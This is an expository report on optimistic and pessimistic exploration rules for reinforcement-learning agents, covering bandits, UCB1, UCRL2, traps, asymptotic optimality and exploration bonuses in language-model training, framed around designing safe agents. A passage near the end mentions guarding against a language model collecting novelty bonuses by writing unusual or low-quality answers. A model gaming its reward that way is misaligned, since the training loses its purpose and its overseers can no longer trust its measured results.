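# Optimism and pessimism under uncertainty in the design of safe agents

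## The choice an agent faces when an action is untried

Optimism and pessimism under uncertainty are two rules an artificial agent can use to choose among actions whose results it cannot yet predict. An optimistic agent rates each action by the best result that the evidence leaves plausible, so it tends to try new actions. A pessimistic agent uses the worst plausible result instead and tends to keep to actions it knows. Both rules belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Researchers designed optimism to make agents explore, whereas the safety case for pessimism starts from designers' inability to list in advance every outcome they want a capable agent to avoid. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this problem by proposing an agent that plans for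 the worst case among the worlds it still finds plausible.

### The agent and its beliefs

At each time step the agent takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a number, the reward. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that picks the next action, or gives odds over the possible next actions, for any history. The value of a policy is the discounted sum of the rewards that the agent can expect from following it:

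$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k}\,\middle|\,h\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $h$ is the history before time $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The factor $1-\gamma$ only rescales the sum, keeping value in the same range as a single reward. The world-model $\nu$ is a hypothesis that gives probabilities for the next observation and reward after any history and action. The same policy can have a high value in one world-model and a low value in another.

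The agent does not know which world-model is true, so it starts with a set of world-models, called the model class, and gives each a prior probability. After each step, it multiplies each model's probability by the probability that model assigned to what happened, then rescales the results to sum to one. The rescaled values are the models' posterior weights. If two models start at 0.5 each, and the first assigned probability 0.9 to the reward that arrived while the second assigned 0.3, their posterior weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

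AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, takes this scheme to its limit. It is the Bayesian agent whose model class holds every computable environment. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) gives each environment $\nu$ a starting weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value under the weighted average of all these models. No computer can run it. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls it limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches AIXI's choice but can never confirm that a guess is final. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is the upper bound on one formal measure of intelligence, the reward an agent can expect across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting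 for more. Theorists therefore use AIXI as an idealization, which lets them study what a rule for handling uncertainty does when intelligence is not the bottleneck.

A Bayesian agent cannot always learn what an untried action would do, however much computing power it has. Two world-models may agree on everything except what follows some action X, which yields high reward in one and zero reward forever in the other. Until the agent takes X, both models assign the same probability to everything it observes, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same number and the ratio between the weights stays as it was in the prior. Evidence about other actions can still change what the agent expects from X, through other models that link the actions' effects, but it cannot distinguish between these two models.

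AIXI averages over the possibilities, with no bonus or penalty for uncertainty. Because it plans many steps ahead, the average includes the value of whatever it would learn from trying X, so AIXI does explore when its prior makes exploring look worthwhile. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) point out in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that it may also stop exploring too early. Whether it avoids a disaster depends on the prior. An extreme case is Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter's "dogmatic prior", which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates. An agent with this prior strongly believes that it will never receive any more reward if it departs from some fixed policy. As long as that policy yields some reward, the agent never departs from it, and so never makes the observation that would refute the belief.

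Optimism and pessimism replace the average with an extreme. Write $\mathcal{P}$ for the set of world-models that the agent still counts as plausible. Then

$$\pi_{\text{optimist}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\max_{\nu\in\mathcal{P}} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h), \qquad \pi_{\text{pessimist}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{P}} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h).$$

The two formulas differ in one word because Cohen and Hutter modelled their pessimist on an optimistic agent that Peter Sunehag and Hutter had published in 2015, replacing the inner maximum with a minimum. A greedy agent uses neither extreme and acts on its current best estimate without considering how much evidence supports it.

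### Two arms, three rules

The simplest setting for these rules is a bandit, named after the slot machine. The agent repeatedly pulls one of a few "arms", each of which gives rewards around a fixed average that the agent does not know. Nothing else changes from one pull to the next.

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that an agent has pulled arm A 900 times, with a mean reward of 0.60, and arm B only 4 times. Around each mean it draws a confidence interval with radius $\sqrt{2\ln N/n}$, where $N$ is the total number of pulls (904) and $n$ is the number of pulls of that arm. For A the radius is about 0.12, so the interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.72. For B the radius is about 1.84, which is wider than the whole range of possible rewards, so the clipped interval runs from 0 to 1 whatever the four pulls returned. The intervals are wide enough that, for a fixed number of pulls, the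 chance of an arm's true average lying outside its interval is at most about three in a trillion by the standard bound.

In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) define the three rules for this setting by the number the agent compares across arms. The optimist compares the upper ends of the intervals, the pessimist compares the lower ends, and the greedy agent, which they call "unbiased", compares the means.

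| Rule | Score of A | Score of B if its mean is 0.50 | Choice | Score of B if its mean is 0.75 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.72 | 1 | B | 1 | B |
| Pessimist | 0.48 | 0 | A | 0 | A |
| Greedy | 0.60 | 0.50 | A | 0.75 | B |

Only the greedy agent reacts to what B's four pulls returned. The optimist and the pessimist both treat four pulls as almost no evidence, but they draw opposite conclusions from that uncertainty.

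The choices that follow matter more than the first one. Suppose that B is actually the worse arm, with an average of 0.50, and the optimist pulls it. B's upper bound stays at the ceiling of 1 until the agent has pulled it about 55 times, then starts to fall. If B keeps averaging 0.50, its upper bound falls below A's after roughly 280 pulls in total, and the optimist returns to A because its own pulls have produced enough evidence against B. By then it has lost about 28 units of reward, or 0.10 per pull.

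Now suppose that B is the better arm, with a true average of 0.75. The pessimist never pulls it, because each pull of A narrows A's interval and raises its lower end towards 0.60, while B's lower end stays at 0. B would need about 185 pulls averaging 0.75 to overtake A. The pessimist therefore earns on average 0.15 less per pull than it would from B, a loss of 150 units after a thousand pulls and 150,000 after a million.

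The greedy agent corrects overestimates of B but not underestimates. If the first four pulls made B look better than it is, the agent pulls it again and the estimate comes down. If they made B look worse than it is, the agent stops pulling it and keeps the false estimate. Suppose B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. Four pulls then produce two or fewer successes about 26 percent of the time, which is enough to send a greedy agent back to A, probably for good.

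The usual measure of such losses is regret, the reward lost by comparison with a stated better policy. In a bandit the better policy is to pull the best arm every time, so over $T$ pulls

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \mu^{*}T - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{a_t}\right],$$

where $\mu^{*}$ is the average of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ the average of the arm pulled at step $t$.

Banihashem and colleagues proved that the failures in the example are general. In their setting, two arms pay 0 or 1, and the agent starts with $N_0$ samples from each. When the two averages are close, the probability that a greedy agent never pulls the better arm again is at least of the order of $1/\sqrt{N_0}$. The same lower bound holds for pessimists of any degree, provided that they have enough starting samples for their level of pessimism. Earlier reasoning had covered only the case in which every starting sample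 of the good arm is zero, which becomes exponentially less likely as $N_0$ grows. The new bound shrinks far more slowly, so a fair amount of starting data does not prevent either agent from failing. As a result, regret grows in proportion to $T$, whereas suitably optimistic rules hold it to the order of $\log T$. The pessimist in the example, with 4 pulls against 900, is almost certain to ignore B, a higher probability of failure than the theorem's lower bound.

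### Pessimism is not risk aversion

An agent that turns down arm B because it doesn't know the odds is being pessimistic. This is easy to confuse with risk aversion, which is a dislike of spread in the outcomes when the odds are known. The economist Frank Knight distinguished between known and unknown odds a century ago, and uncertainty to which an agent has no grounds to assign probabilities is still called "Knightian uncertainty".

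Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, illustrate the difference between risk aversion and pessimism with boxes of ten marbles. The player picks a box and receives the payoff of a marble drawn from it at random. In one case, the left box always pays zero, while the right box pays zero on average with a variance of 1. A risk-averse agent scores each box by its mean minus a multiple of its variance, so it takes the left one. A risk-neutral pessimist is indifferent because it knows the odds and payoffs for both. In another case, the right box holds only blue marbles, and the player doesn't know what they pay. The pessimist scores that box by the worst of several candidate beliefs about blue marbles, so it takes the left box. The risk-averse agent cannot score the right box because it has no probabilities for the payoff.

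A Bayesian, however, can always assign odds. If each blue marble is given an equal chance of paying −1, 0 or +1, the box pays zero on average, and an agent that maximizes expected payoff is again indifferent. This is a coherent way to act, and AIXI does the same on a much larger scale. A pessimist does not rely on a single prior, and many people don't either. In Daniel Ellsberg's experiments, subjects preferred the box with known contents whichever color carried the prize, which no single belief about the unknown box can explain.

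Pessimism and risk aversion respond differently to data. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) uses the standard terms "epistemic uncertainty", which comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks as the agent gathers data, and "aleatoric uncertainty", which comes from chance in the events themselves and does not shrink. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 0 or 1 with an average of 0.60, and a new arm C gives exactly 0.55 every time. After a million pulls of each, the pessimist's interval for A extends only about 0.005 on either side of the average, so it chooses A. An agent that subtracts the variance from the mean gives A a score of 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36 and still chooses C, even after a billion pulls.

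A single choice is not enough to tell whether an agent is pessimistic or risk-averse, and Banihashem and colleagues allow that their pessimistic agents could equally be risk-averse. The field's vocabulary adds to the difficulty. For example, Ebtekar and Cohen describe their agent as "risk-averse" towards novel schemes, but it maximizes expected value in the ordinary way and avoids the unfamiliar, which this report calls pessimism.

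### When a trial cannot be undone

In the two-arm example, pessimism looks worse than optimism, because the optimist lost about 28 units finding out that B was worse, while the pessimist's possible loss had no limit. But a bandit has only one state, so after a bad pull the agent faces the same arms as before, and a wrong trial loses at most one step's reward.

In most environments, a mistake can lose more reward than it would in a bandit, because the agent can enter a trap, a state of low reward that it cannot leave. Much of reinforcement learning theory excludes traps by assuming that the environment is ergodic, which Aslanides informally takes to mean that the agent can move around it without ever making an unrecoverable mistake. Without that assumption, an agent that earns 0.60 a step with a discount factor of 0.99 puts at risk future rewards worth 60. One bad pull in a bandit loses at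 most 0.60, while one step into a trap that gives no reward loses all 60, or 600 if the discount factor is 0.999. An optimistic agent also cannot correct this mistake as it would others. It enters the trap because some plausible world-model predicts a high reward there, and although it learns that the prediction was false, it has no further choices in which to use that knowledge.

Traps also make regret a poor measure of an agent's performance. Cohen and Hutter note that because of traps, regret bounds are impossible in general environments. For example, an agent may face two doors, one leading to steady reward and the other to a trap, with nothing in its history to indicate which is which. Whatever rule it follows, there is a world in which that rule picks the wrong door at least half the time, and once trapped, the agent falls further behind an informed one at every step. Pessimism doesn't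 help here, since the worst plausible result is the same for both doors. A pessimist is safer only when it already has a tolerable option to fall back on. An agent that explores thoroughly is even worse off, because it must eventually open every door.

For this reason, many designs for cautious agents add a mentor, a trusted human or policy that can choose an action on the agent's behalf. Ebtekar and Cohen argue that an agent in a fully general environment cannot guarantee safety without some outside guidance. The mentor in their design has to know one safe action when asked, which is easier than recognizing every dangerous one. A mentor also supplies evidence that a pessimistic agent will not collect itself. If a mentor pulled arm B about 185 times and it kept yielding 0.75, B's lower bound would rise above A's, and the agent would switch to B.

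## How optimism makes an agent explore

An optimistic agent pulls arm B by following its own rule, without needing a mentor. The optimist in the two-arm example followed UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"), a bandit algorithm that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) introduced in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*.

### The bonus in UCB1

UCB1 pulls every arm once. After that it always pulls the arm with the highest index:

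$$\bar{x}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_j}}$$

This is the upper end of the confidence interval from the two-arm example. Here $\bar{x}_j$ is arm $j$'s mean reward so far, $n_j$ is its number of pulls, and $n$ is the total number of pulls. The square root is the bonus for uncertainty.

The bonus shrinks as the agent pulls the arm, because a mean over more pulls is more reliable. It halves when the number of pulls quadruples. Its exact form comes from the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound. For rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that the mean of $s$ pulls is at least $c$ below the true average is at most $e^{-2sc^2}$, and so is the chance that it is at least $c$ above. If $c$ is the UCB1 bonus at time $t$, each chance is at most $t^{-4}$.

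An arm's bonus grows while the agent leaves it alone, because $\ln n$ keeps rising. Every neglected arm therefore eventually has the highest index again, so an unlucky start cannot make the agent abandon an arm permanently, as it can with the greedy agent. The growth is slow, since going from a thousand pulls to a million only doubles the logarithm, which raises the bonus of an arm left alone in that time by 41 percent.

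Auer and colleagues use these two properties to limit how often UCB1 pulls a bad arm. Suppose that arm $i$ is worse than the best arm by a gap $\Delta$, and that UCB1 pulls it anyway at time $t$. Its index must be at least as high as the best arm's, so at least one of these must hold:

- The best arm's mean so far is too low by at least its bonus.
- Arm $i$'s mean so far is too high by at least its bonus.
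- Arm $i$'s bonus is still larger than $\Delta/2$.

The errors in the means are so improbable that, summed over all times and all possible pull counts, they account for at most $\pi^2/3$ pulls, or about 3.3, however long the agent runs. A bonus larger than $\Delta/2$ is impossible once the agent has pulled arm $i$ at least $8\ln n/\Delta^2$ times. The expected number of pulls is therefore at most

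$$\mathbb{E}[n_i] \le \frac{8\ln n}{\Delta^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}.$$

Each of these pulls loses $\Delta$, so regret grows with the logarithm of time. When A averages 0.60 and B averages 0.50, the upper bound on pulls of B is about 11,000 in the first million pulls and about 16,600 in the first billion. UCB1 actually pulls B less often, about 2,500 times in the first million if the sample means stay close to the true averages, for a loss of 250 units. The pessimist lost 150,000 units over the same period when B was the better arm.

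Logarithmic growth is also the best possible. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, under mild assumptions, any rule that does well across all such problems must keep testing each bad arm at a logarithmic rate. If arms A and B give rewards of 0 or 1 with averages of 0.60 and 0.50, this minimum is roughly 680 pulls of B in the first million.

An agent can reach logarithmic regret without optimism if it usually acts greedily but pulls a random arm with a small probability that falls in proportion to $1/n$. To set that probability, the designer has to know a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the next. If the probability is constant instead, regret grows in proportion to time, because the agent keeps wasting the same share of its pulls. In experiments of 100,000 pulls each, Auer and colleagues found that the randomized rule almost always did best when tuned optimally but deteriorated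 quickly otherwise. A variant of UCB1 that estimates each arm's variance performed about as well in most cases without such tuning, although they could not prove a regret bound for it.

### Why a wrong guess corrects itself

The general argument for optimism is that an optimistic choice either pays off or yields the evidence that removes the optimism. A few inequalities make this precise. Let $U_j$ be the upper end of arm $j$'s interval, and suppose that every interval contains the true average. If the optimist pulls arm $a$, then $U_a$ is at least as high as the best arm's upper end, which is at least as high as the best arm's true average $\mu^*$. So

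$$\mu^* - \mu_a \le U_a - \mu_a \le \text{width of } a\text{'s interval}.$$

An optimistic agent's loss from a choice is at most its uncertainty about the arm it chose. Each pull reduces that uncertainty, so the agent cannot keep losing a lot on the same arm.

A pessimist pulls the arm whose interval has the highest lower end. The same algebra then limits its loss to the width of the *best* arm's interval, but the pessimist may never pull that arm, so the interval may never narrow.

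The argument requires that the truth remain among the possibilities the agent considers plausible, and that the agent still be able to act on what it learns. The second condition always holds in a bandit.

### Optimism about where actions lead

In most problems an action also changes the agent's situation. The standard model is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent moves among states, and the reward and the probability of each next state depend only on the current state and action. An action with a low immediate reward may be worth taking because of the states it leads to, so the agent has to plan while uncertain about these probabilities as well as the rewards.

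UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) presented in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, extends upper confidence bounds to this setting. It works in episodes. At the start of each one, the agent estimates the mean reward and the next-state probabilities for every pair of a state and an action. It then treats an MDP as plausible if, for every pair, the mean reward lies within

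$$\sqrt{\frac{7\ln(2SAt/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of its estimate, and the next-state probabilities lie within

$$\sqrt{\frac{14\,S\ln(2At/\delta)}{N}}$$

of theirs, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences. $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $t$ is the time, $N$ is the number of earlier trials of the pair (counted as 1 if there were none), and $\delta$ is the probability of failure that the designer accepts. As in UCB1, the radii shrink with trials and grow slowly with time.

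The agent then looks for the policy and the plausible MDP that together give the highest long-run average reward. There are infinitely many plausible MDPs, but the most favorable one is easy to build. For each state and action, the agent assumes the highest plausible reward and shifts as much probability as the radius allows from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one. For an untried action, the radii don't rule out any reward or next state, so the agent plans as if the action gave the maximum reward and led straight to the best state. This can send the agent through several familiar states to reach one untried action, which a bonus on the immediate reward alone would not do.

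The agent follows the resulting policy until it has doubled the number of times it has tried some state-action pair, and then plans again. In the proof, each change of plan can lose several steps' worth of reward. The doubling rule limits this loss by keeping the number of changes to the order of $\log T$ over $T$ steps.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of UCRL2 against the best long-run average reward is at most

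$$34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\ln(T/\delta)}.$$

Regret therefore grows roughly with the square root of time, so the average loss per step goes to zero. Jaksch and colleagues also proved that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$ on some MDP. Apart from constants and logarithms, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt{DS}$.

The upper bound is a loose worst-case guarantee. With ten states, four actions, $D = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it guarantees an average loss of at most 0.1 per step only after about 132 billion steps.

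$D$ is the diameter of the MDP. The fastest policy for getting from one state to another takes some average number of steps, and $D$ is the largest such number over all pairs of states. If $D$ is finite, the agent can always return to any state, whatever it has done. This is weaker than strict ergodicity, which requires *every* policy to reach every state eventually, but it still excludes traps. Jaksch and colleagues explain that some such condition seems necessary because exploring may take the agent into a bad part of the MDP, and it may need up to $D$ steps to get out. If there is no way out, $D$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

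### Optimism over arbitrary hypotheses

UCRL2 also relies on the Markov assumption that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. Sunehag and Hutter (2012) dropped this assumption in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, an early version of the work on which Cohen and Hutter modelled their pessimist. Sunehag and Hutter's agent starts with any finite class of world-models that contains the true environment. In the simplest case the models are all deterministic, so each predicts one observation and reward after any history and action.

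The agent follows the plan with the highest value in any model that fits its history. It discards a model when an observation or reward contradicts it. If its current plan was based on a discarded model, the agent makes a new plan using the most favorable remaining model.

A class of three environments is small enough to work through by hand. Each environment has three levers, A, B and C, and the discount factor is 0.9.

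| Environment | Lever A | Lever B | Lever C | Best plan | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 on the first two pulls in a row, then 1 on each further pull | 0 | Always B | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | Always C | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | Always A | 0.60 |

Suppose that environment 3 is the true one. The agent begins with environment 1, which has the highest value, and pulls B. It receives 0, as all three models predicted, so it discards none of them. The plan now looks even better, because the reward of 1 in environment 1 is a step closer, which raises the remaining value to 0.90. The agent pulls B again and receives another 0. On the third pull environment 1 predicts a reward of 1, but the agent receives 0 and discards that model. It then turns to environment 2, pulls C, receives 0 instead of 0.8, and discards that model too. From the fifth step on it pulls A, having missed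 four rewards of 0.6 because of its mistaken optimism.

In environment 2, the agent would settle on C after three failed pulls of B. In environment 1, it would act optimally from the start. A pessimist would pull A forever in all three cases, since B and C give no reward in the worst environment. A Bayesian agent might do the same. If it gives environment 3 a prior probability of 0.98 and the others 0.01 each, the expected gain from testing B or C is too small to make up for the lost rewards. It also learns nothing from pulling A, which gives a reward of 0.6 in every environment, so its beliefs never change. Sunehag and Hutter note that Bayesian agents can fail in finite deterministic classes even when every model has a positive prior weight. Their optimist avoids this failure by ignoring prior weights.

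For any finite deterministic class $\mathcal{M}$, they proved that the agent eventually acts optimally, and they limited the number of steps on which it does not. With value scaled to the range of a single reward, the value of continuing with the agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best available value on all but at most

$$|\mathcal{M}|\,\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}$$

steps. In the example, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 138 steps, and the agent needed four.

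The proof again argues that an optimistic agent either gets about the value it expected or discovers that its model is wrong. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards more than about 46 steps away contribute less than 0.01 in total to the value. If the agent's favorite model predicts the next 46 steps correctly, the agent receives nearly the value that the model assigned to the plan, which was at least as high as the true optimum. A larger shortfall can occur only in the 46 steps before the agent discards its favorite, and the agent discards fewer models than it started with. It may keep a false favorite forever if that model is wrong only about actions the plan never takes.

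The bound grows in proportion to the number of models, so it is useful for small classes but gives no guarantee for an infinite class such as AIXI's.

Stochastic models need a different test, because no observation can contradict a model that gives every outcome some probability. The agent discards a model when the probability that model assigns to the whole history falls below a fraction $z$ of the highest probability any model assigns to that history. Suppose a lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.50, but a false model puts the probability at 0.75. With $z = 0.01$, the agent discards the false model after about 32 pulls if half of them give the reward. A model can also stop being the most favorable one without being discarded, so the agent chooses its model again at every step.

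The agent can now discard the true model by chance, with probability at most $z(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$, or 2 percent for three models and $z = 0.01$. A smaller $z$ makes this error rarer, but the agent then takes longer to discard false models. The guarantee is also weaker. If the agent keeps the true model, its value comes within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the optimum after some finite time, but Sunehag and Hutter give no bound on that time.

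They also cover some infinite classes, called compact, which a finite number of models can approximate to any desired accuracy, such as the set of all MDPs with a given number of states. In these classes, models close to the true one may fit the data slightly better by luck, so the agent would probably discard the true model. To prevent this, the agent keeps every model within a certain radius of one that remains plausible, and shrinks the radius to zero as data accumulate. A designer who accepts a fixed $\varepsilon$ can instead pick a finite set of representative models and use the algorithm for finite classes. In broader classes, eventual optimality may be impossible for any agent.

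### A false hope that cannot be tested twice

Optimism can fail in environments with traps, even though these theorems don't assume that the agent can undo its mistakes. To see why, suppose environment 3 is the same as before, except that the first pull of B breaks the machine and every lever gives a reward of 0 from then on.

Environment 1 still has the highest value, so the agent pulls B. The reward is 0, which environment 1 also predicted, so the agent has no sign that anything has gone wrong. It discards environment 1 on the third pull and environment 2 on the fourth. By the fifth step it has the right model, but it has already permanently given up 0.6 per step.

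The theorem still holds because it compares the agent with the best policy *from the current history onwards*. Once the machine has broken, all policies earn 0, so anything the agent does is optimal. By this measure, the agent made one suboptimal choice in the broken world and four in the harmless one. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out the same problem with an agent that enters an inescapable "hell" and counts as optimal afterwards. They consider this apparently unavoidable when an agent learns in environments without a guaranteed way back.

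Ignoring the prior makes matters worse here, because the agent pulls B even if the designer thought environment 1 had a one-in-a-million chance of being the true one. In the harmless version, ignoring the prior kept the agent from the Bayesian's false certainty. Adding models to the class does not help, since an extra model can raise the highest plausible value of an untried action but never lower it.

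### Optimistic bonuses in language-model training

A failed trial does little harm when a language model is training on math problems. A wrong answer wastes one sample, and the next attempt starts from the same question. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each question, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If every answer is wrong, the model learns nothing from that question, so exploration matters most on the hardest questions.

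Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that GRPO also narrows the search. As a model concentrates on the right answers to questions it has solved, it produces fewer distinct answers to those it has not. They added a bonus modelled on UCB1:

$$b(x,a) = \min\left\{1, \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

where $N(x,a)$ is the number of times the model has given final answer $a$ to question $x$. Counting whole texts would be hopeless, since there are exponentially many, but the untrained models gave fewer than 50 distinct final answers per question on average.

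Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base separately on 7,500 easier and 3,840 harder questions, with three runs per setting. The plain bonus consistently helped the models solve more training questions, but on test questions it clearly helped only Llama trained on the easier set. The researchers suggest that the bonus fits the problem badly. UCB1 repeats an action because its rewards are noisy, but one check is enough to show that a math answer is wrong, so the bonus may reward models for repeating wrong answers.

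To remedy this, they subtracted a constant from the bonus. If the constant is 0.5, an answer earns a bonus until the model has given it four times and a penalty after that. This version beat GRPO on test questions across both models and datasets, but it barely changed the variety of answers within a single batch. For unsolved questions, a batch of eight contained 4.86 distinct answers on average, compared with 4.81 for GRPO. A direct penalty on repeats within the batch raised the average to 5.39.

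Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measured novelty by the model's internal activity instead. They averaged the model's last-layer activations over a response to get a vector $h$, and gave the response a bonus proportional to

$$h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_i h_i h_i^{\top},$$

where the sum runs over the group of responses to the same question, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The bonus is large when $h$ points in a direction that few other responses share. If each kind of response had a direction of its own, the formula would reduce to $1/(\lambda + N)$, where $N$ is the number of responses of that kind. It is a count that also works when no two responses are identical.

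The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 math competition, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct trained with the bonus did as well with 80 samples as the GRPO version did with 256. Across three benchmarks, it needed 3.2 to 13.4 times fewer samples to match GRPO's result at 256. It did slightly worse when $k$ was low.

This bonus is only partly optimistic in the sense of UCB1. Tuyls and colleagues recompute $\Sigma$ for every batch, so a response can receive the bonus again no matter how often the model produced it in earlier batches. The method has no equivalent of the shrinking interval in the UCB1 proof, and the support for it comes from its measured results.

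A bonus also rewards the model for something other than correct answers. *CDE* (2025) gives a bonus for responses to which the model assigns low probability. It limits the bonus to a fraction of the original reward, because an unlimited one could favor improbable text of poor quality. Song and colleagues excluded the final answer from the training update so that the model could not learn to collect bonuses by writing unusual answers.

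## Why thorough exploration is dangerous when mistakes are permanent

A lever that may break the machine is a problem for every agent, optimistic or not. An example with two levers shows how large the loss must be. Lever A gives a reward of 0.6 on every pull while the machine works. The agent has never tried lever B and considers two worlds possible. In the good world, B gives 0.9 on every pull. In the trap world, the first pull of B breaks the machine, and both levers give 0 from then on.

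Only a pull of B can rule out the trap, and if the trap is there, that pull springs it.

Suppose the agent runs for $T$ steps and on average spends a share $x$ of them on A before it first pulls B, with $x = 1$ if it never does. This share is the same in both worlds, because the agent cannot tell them apart until it pulls B. In the good world it loses 0.3 on each step before it tries B, so its regret is at least $0.3xT$. In the trap world it loses 0.6 on each step from the first pull of B onwards, so its regret is $0.6(1-x)T$. Raising $x$ increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at $x = 2/3$, where both are $0.2T$. Every rule therefore loses an average of at least 0.2 per step in one of the two worlds, however long the agent runs.

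This is why regret bounds fail in general environments. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), theorists usually get around the problem by assuming that there are no traps or by dividing time into episodes. If they use episodes, they may reset the agent after each one or judge it only against what was still possible when the episode began. Kosoy points out that algorithms with guarantees of this kind for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

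### Optimality in the long run

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker standard than low regret. It requires the agent to do as well as possible eventually, starting from wherever it then is. Lattimore and Hutter defined two versions in 2011. Let $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_t)$ be the highest value available in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_t$, and $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_t)$ the value of the agent's own policy. The agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class,

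$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_t) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if only the average shortfall has to vanish:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_t) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_t)\right] \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

In environments that involve chance, the limits must hold with probability 1. A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of time it spends on them approaches zero. In a bandit problem, UCB1 meets the weak standard but not the strong one, because it keeps testing the worse arm forever, though less and less often.

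How demanding these standards are depends on the class of environments. Lattimore and Hutter proved that, if the discounting is computable, no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in every deterministic environment that a computer program can generate. Their proof uses an environment where "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down" choices there. But in another environment, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for each further "down", and this agent would never find it. An agent that explores at random has some chance of producing any such run. One such agent, Inq, explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn, and it is strongly optimal under ordinary discounting.

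On the two-lever machine, an agent must eventually pull B to meet either standard in both worlds, but pulling B ruins the agent in the trap world.

### The agent that must try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that the same thing happens on a much larger scale. They consider agents that are asymptotically optimal in every environment with computable probabilities. Their "No Heaven Assumption" is that, with rewards between 0 and 1, no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches 1. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, but not on nearly every step that carries significant weight in its value.

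The main step is a "Try Everything" lemma. Take any finite plan that a program could carry out, and any situation that a program could recognize and that recurs forever. A strongly optimal agent will carry out that plan from that situation infinitely many times. The proof is by contradiction, and the case of a single button contains the main idea:

1. Suppose that the agent presses the button only five times in its life, although it has endless opportunities to press it again.
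2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the sixth press, and then gives the maximum reward forever.
3. A program can generate this environment, so the agent must be asymptotically optimal there too.
4. The agent never presses the button a sixth time, so it has the same experiences in both environments. By the No Heaven Assumption, its value stays below 1 by some fixed margin.
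5. In the second environment, one more press would have a value of 1 at every new opportunity. The agent's shortfall therefore never vanishes, which contradicts step 3.

The agent can never stop trying, however often it fails, because even after five million useless presses there is still a computable environment in which the next one leads to heaven. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to plans with several steps, one step at a time.

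The theorem follows from the lemma. An event is "accessible infinitely often" if there is a recurring situation from which some plan of fixed length would bring it about with at least a fixed probability $\varepsilon$. By the lemma, the agent carries out this plan repeatedly. After $n$ separate attempts, the probability that the event has still not happened is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, this bound is 37 percent after 100 attempts and 0.004 percent after 1,000. Therefore, with probability 1, every event either happens or stops being accessible. For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers only events that remain accessible in a positive share of all steps.

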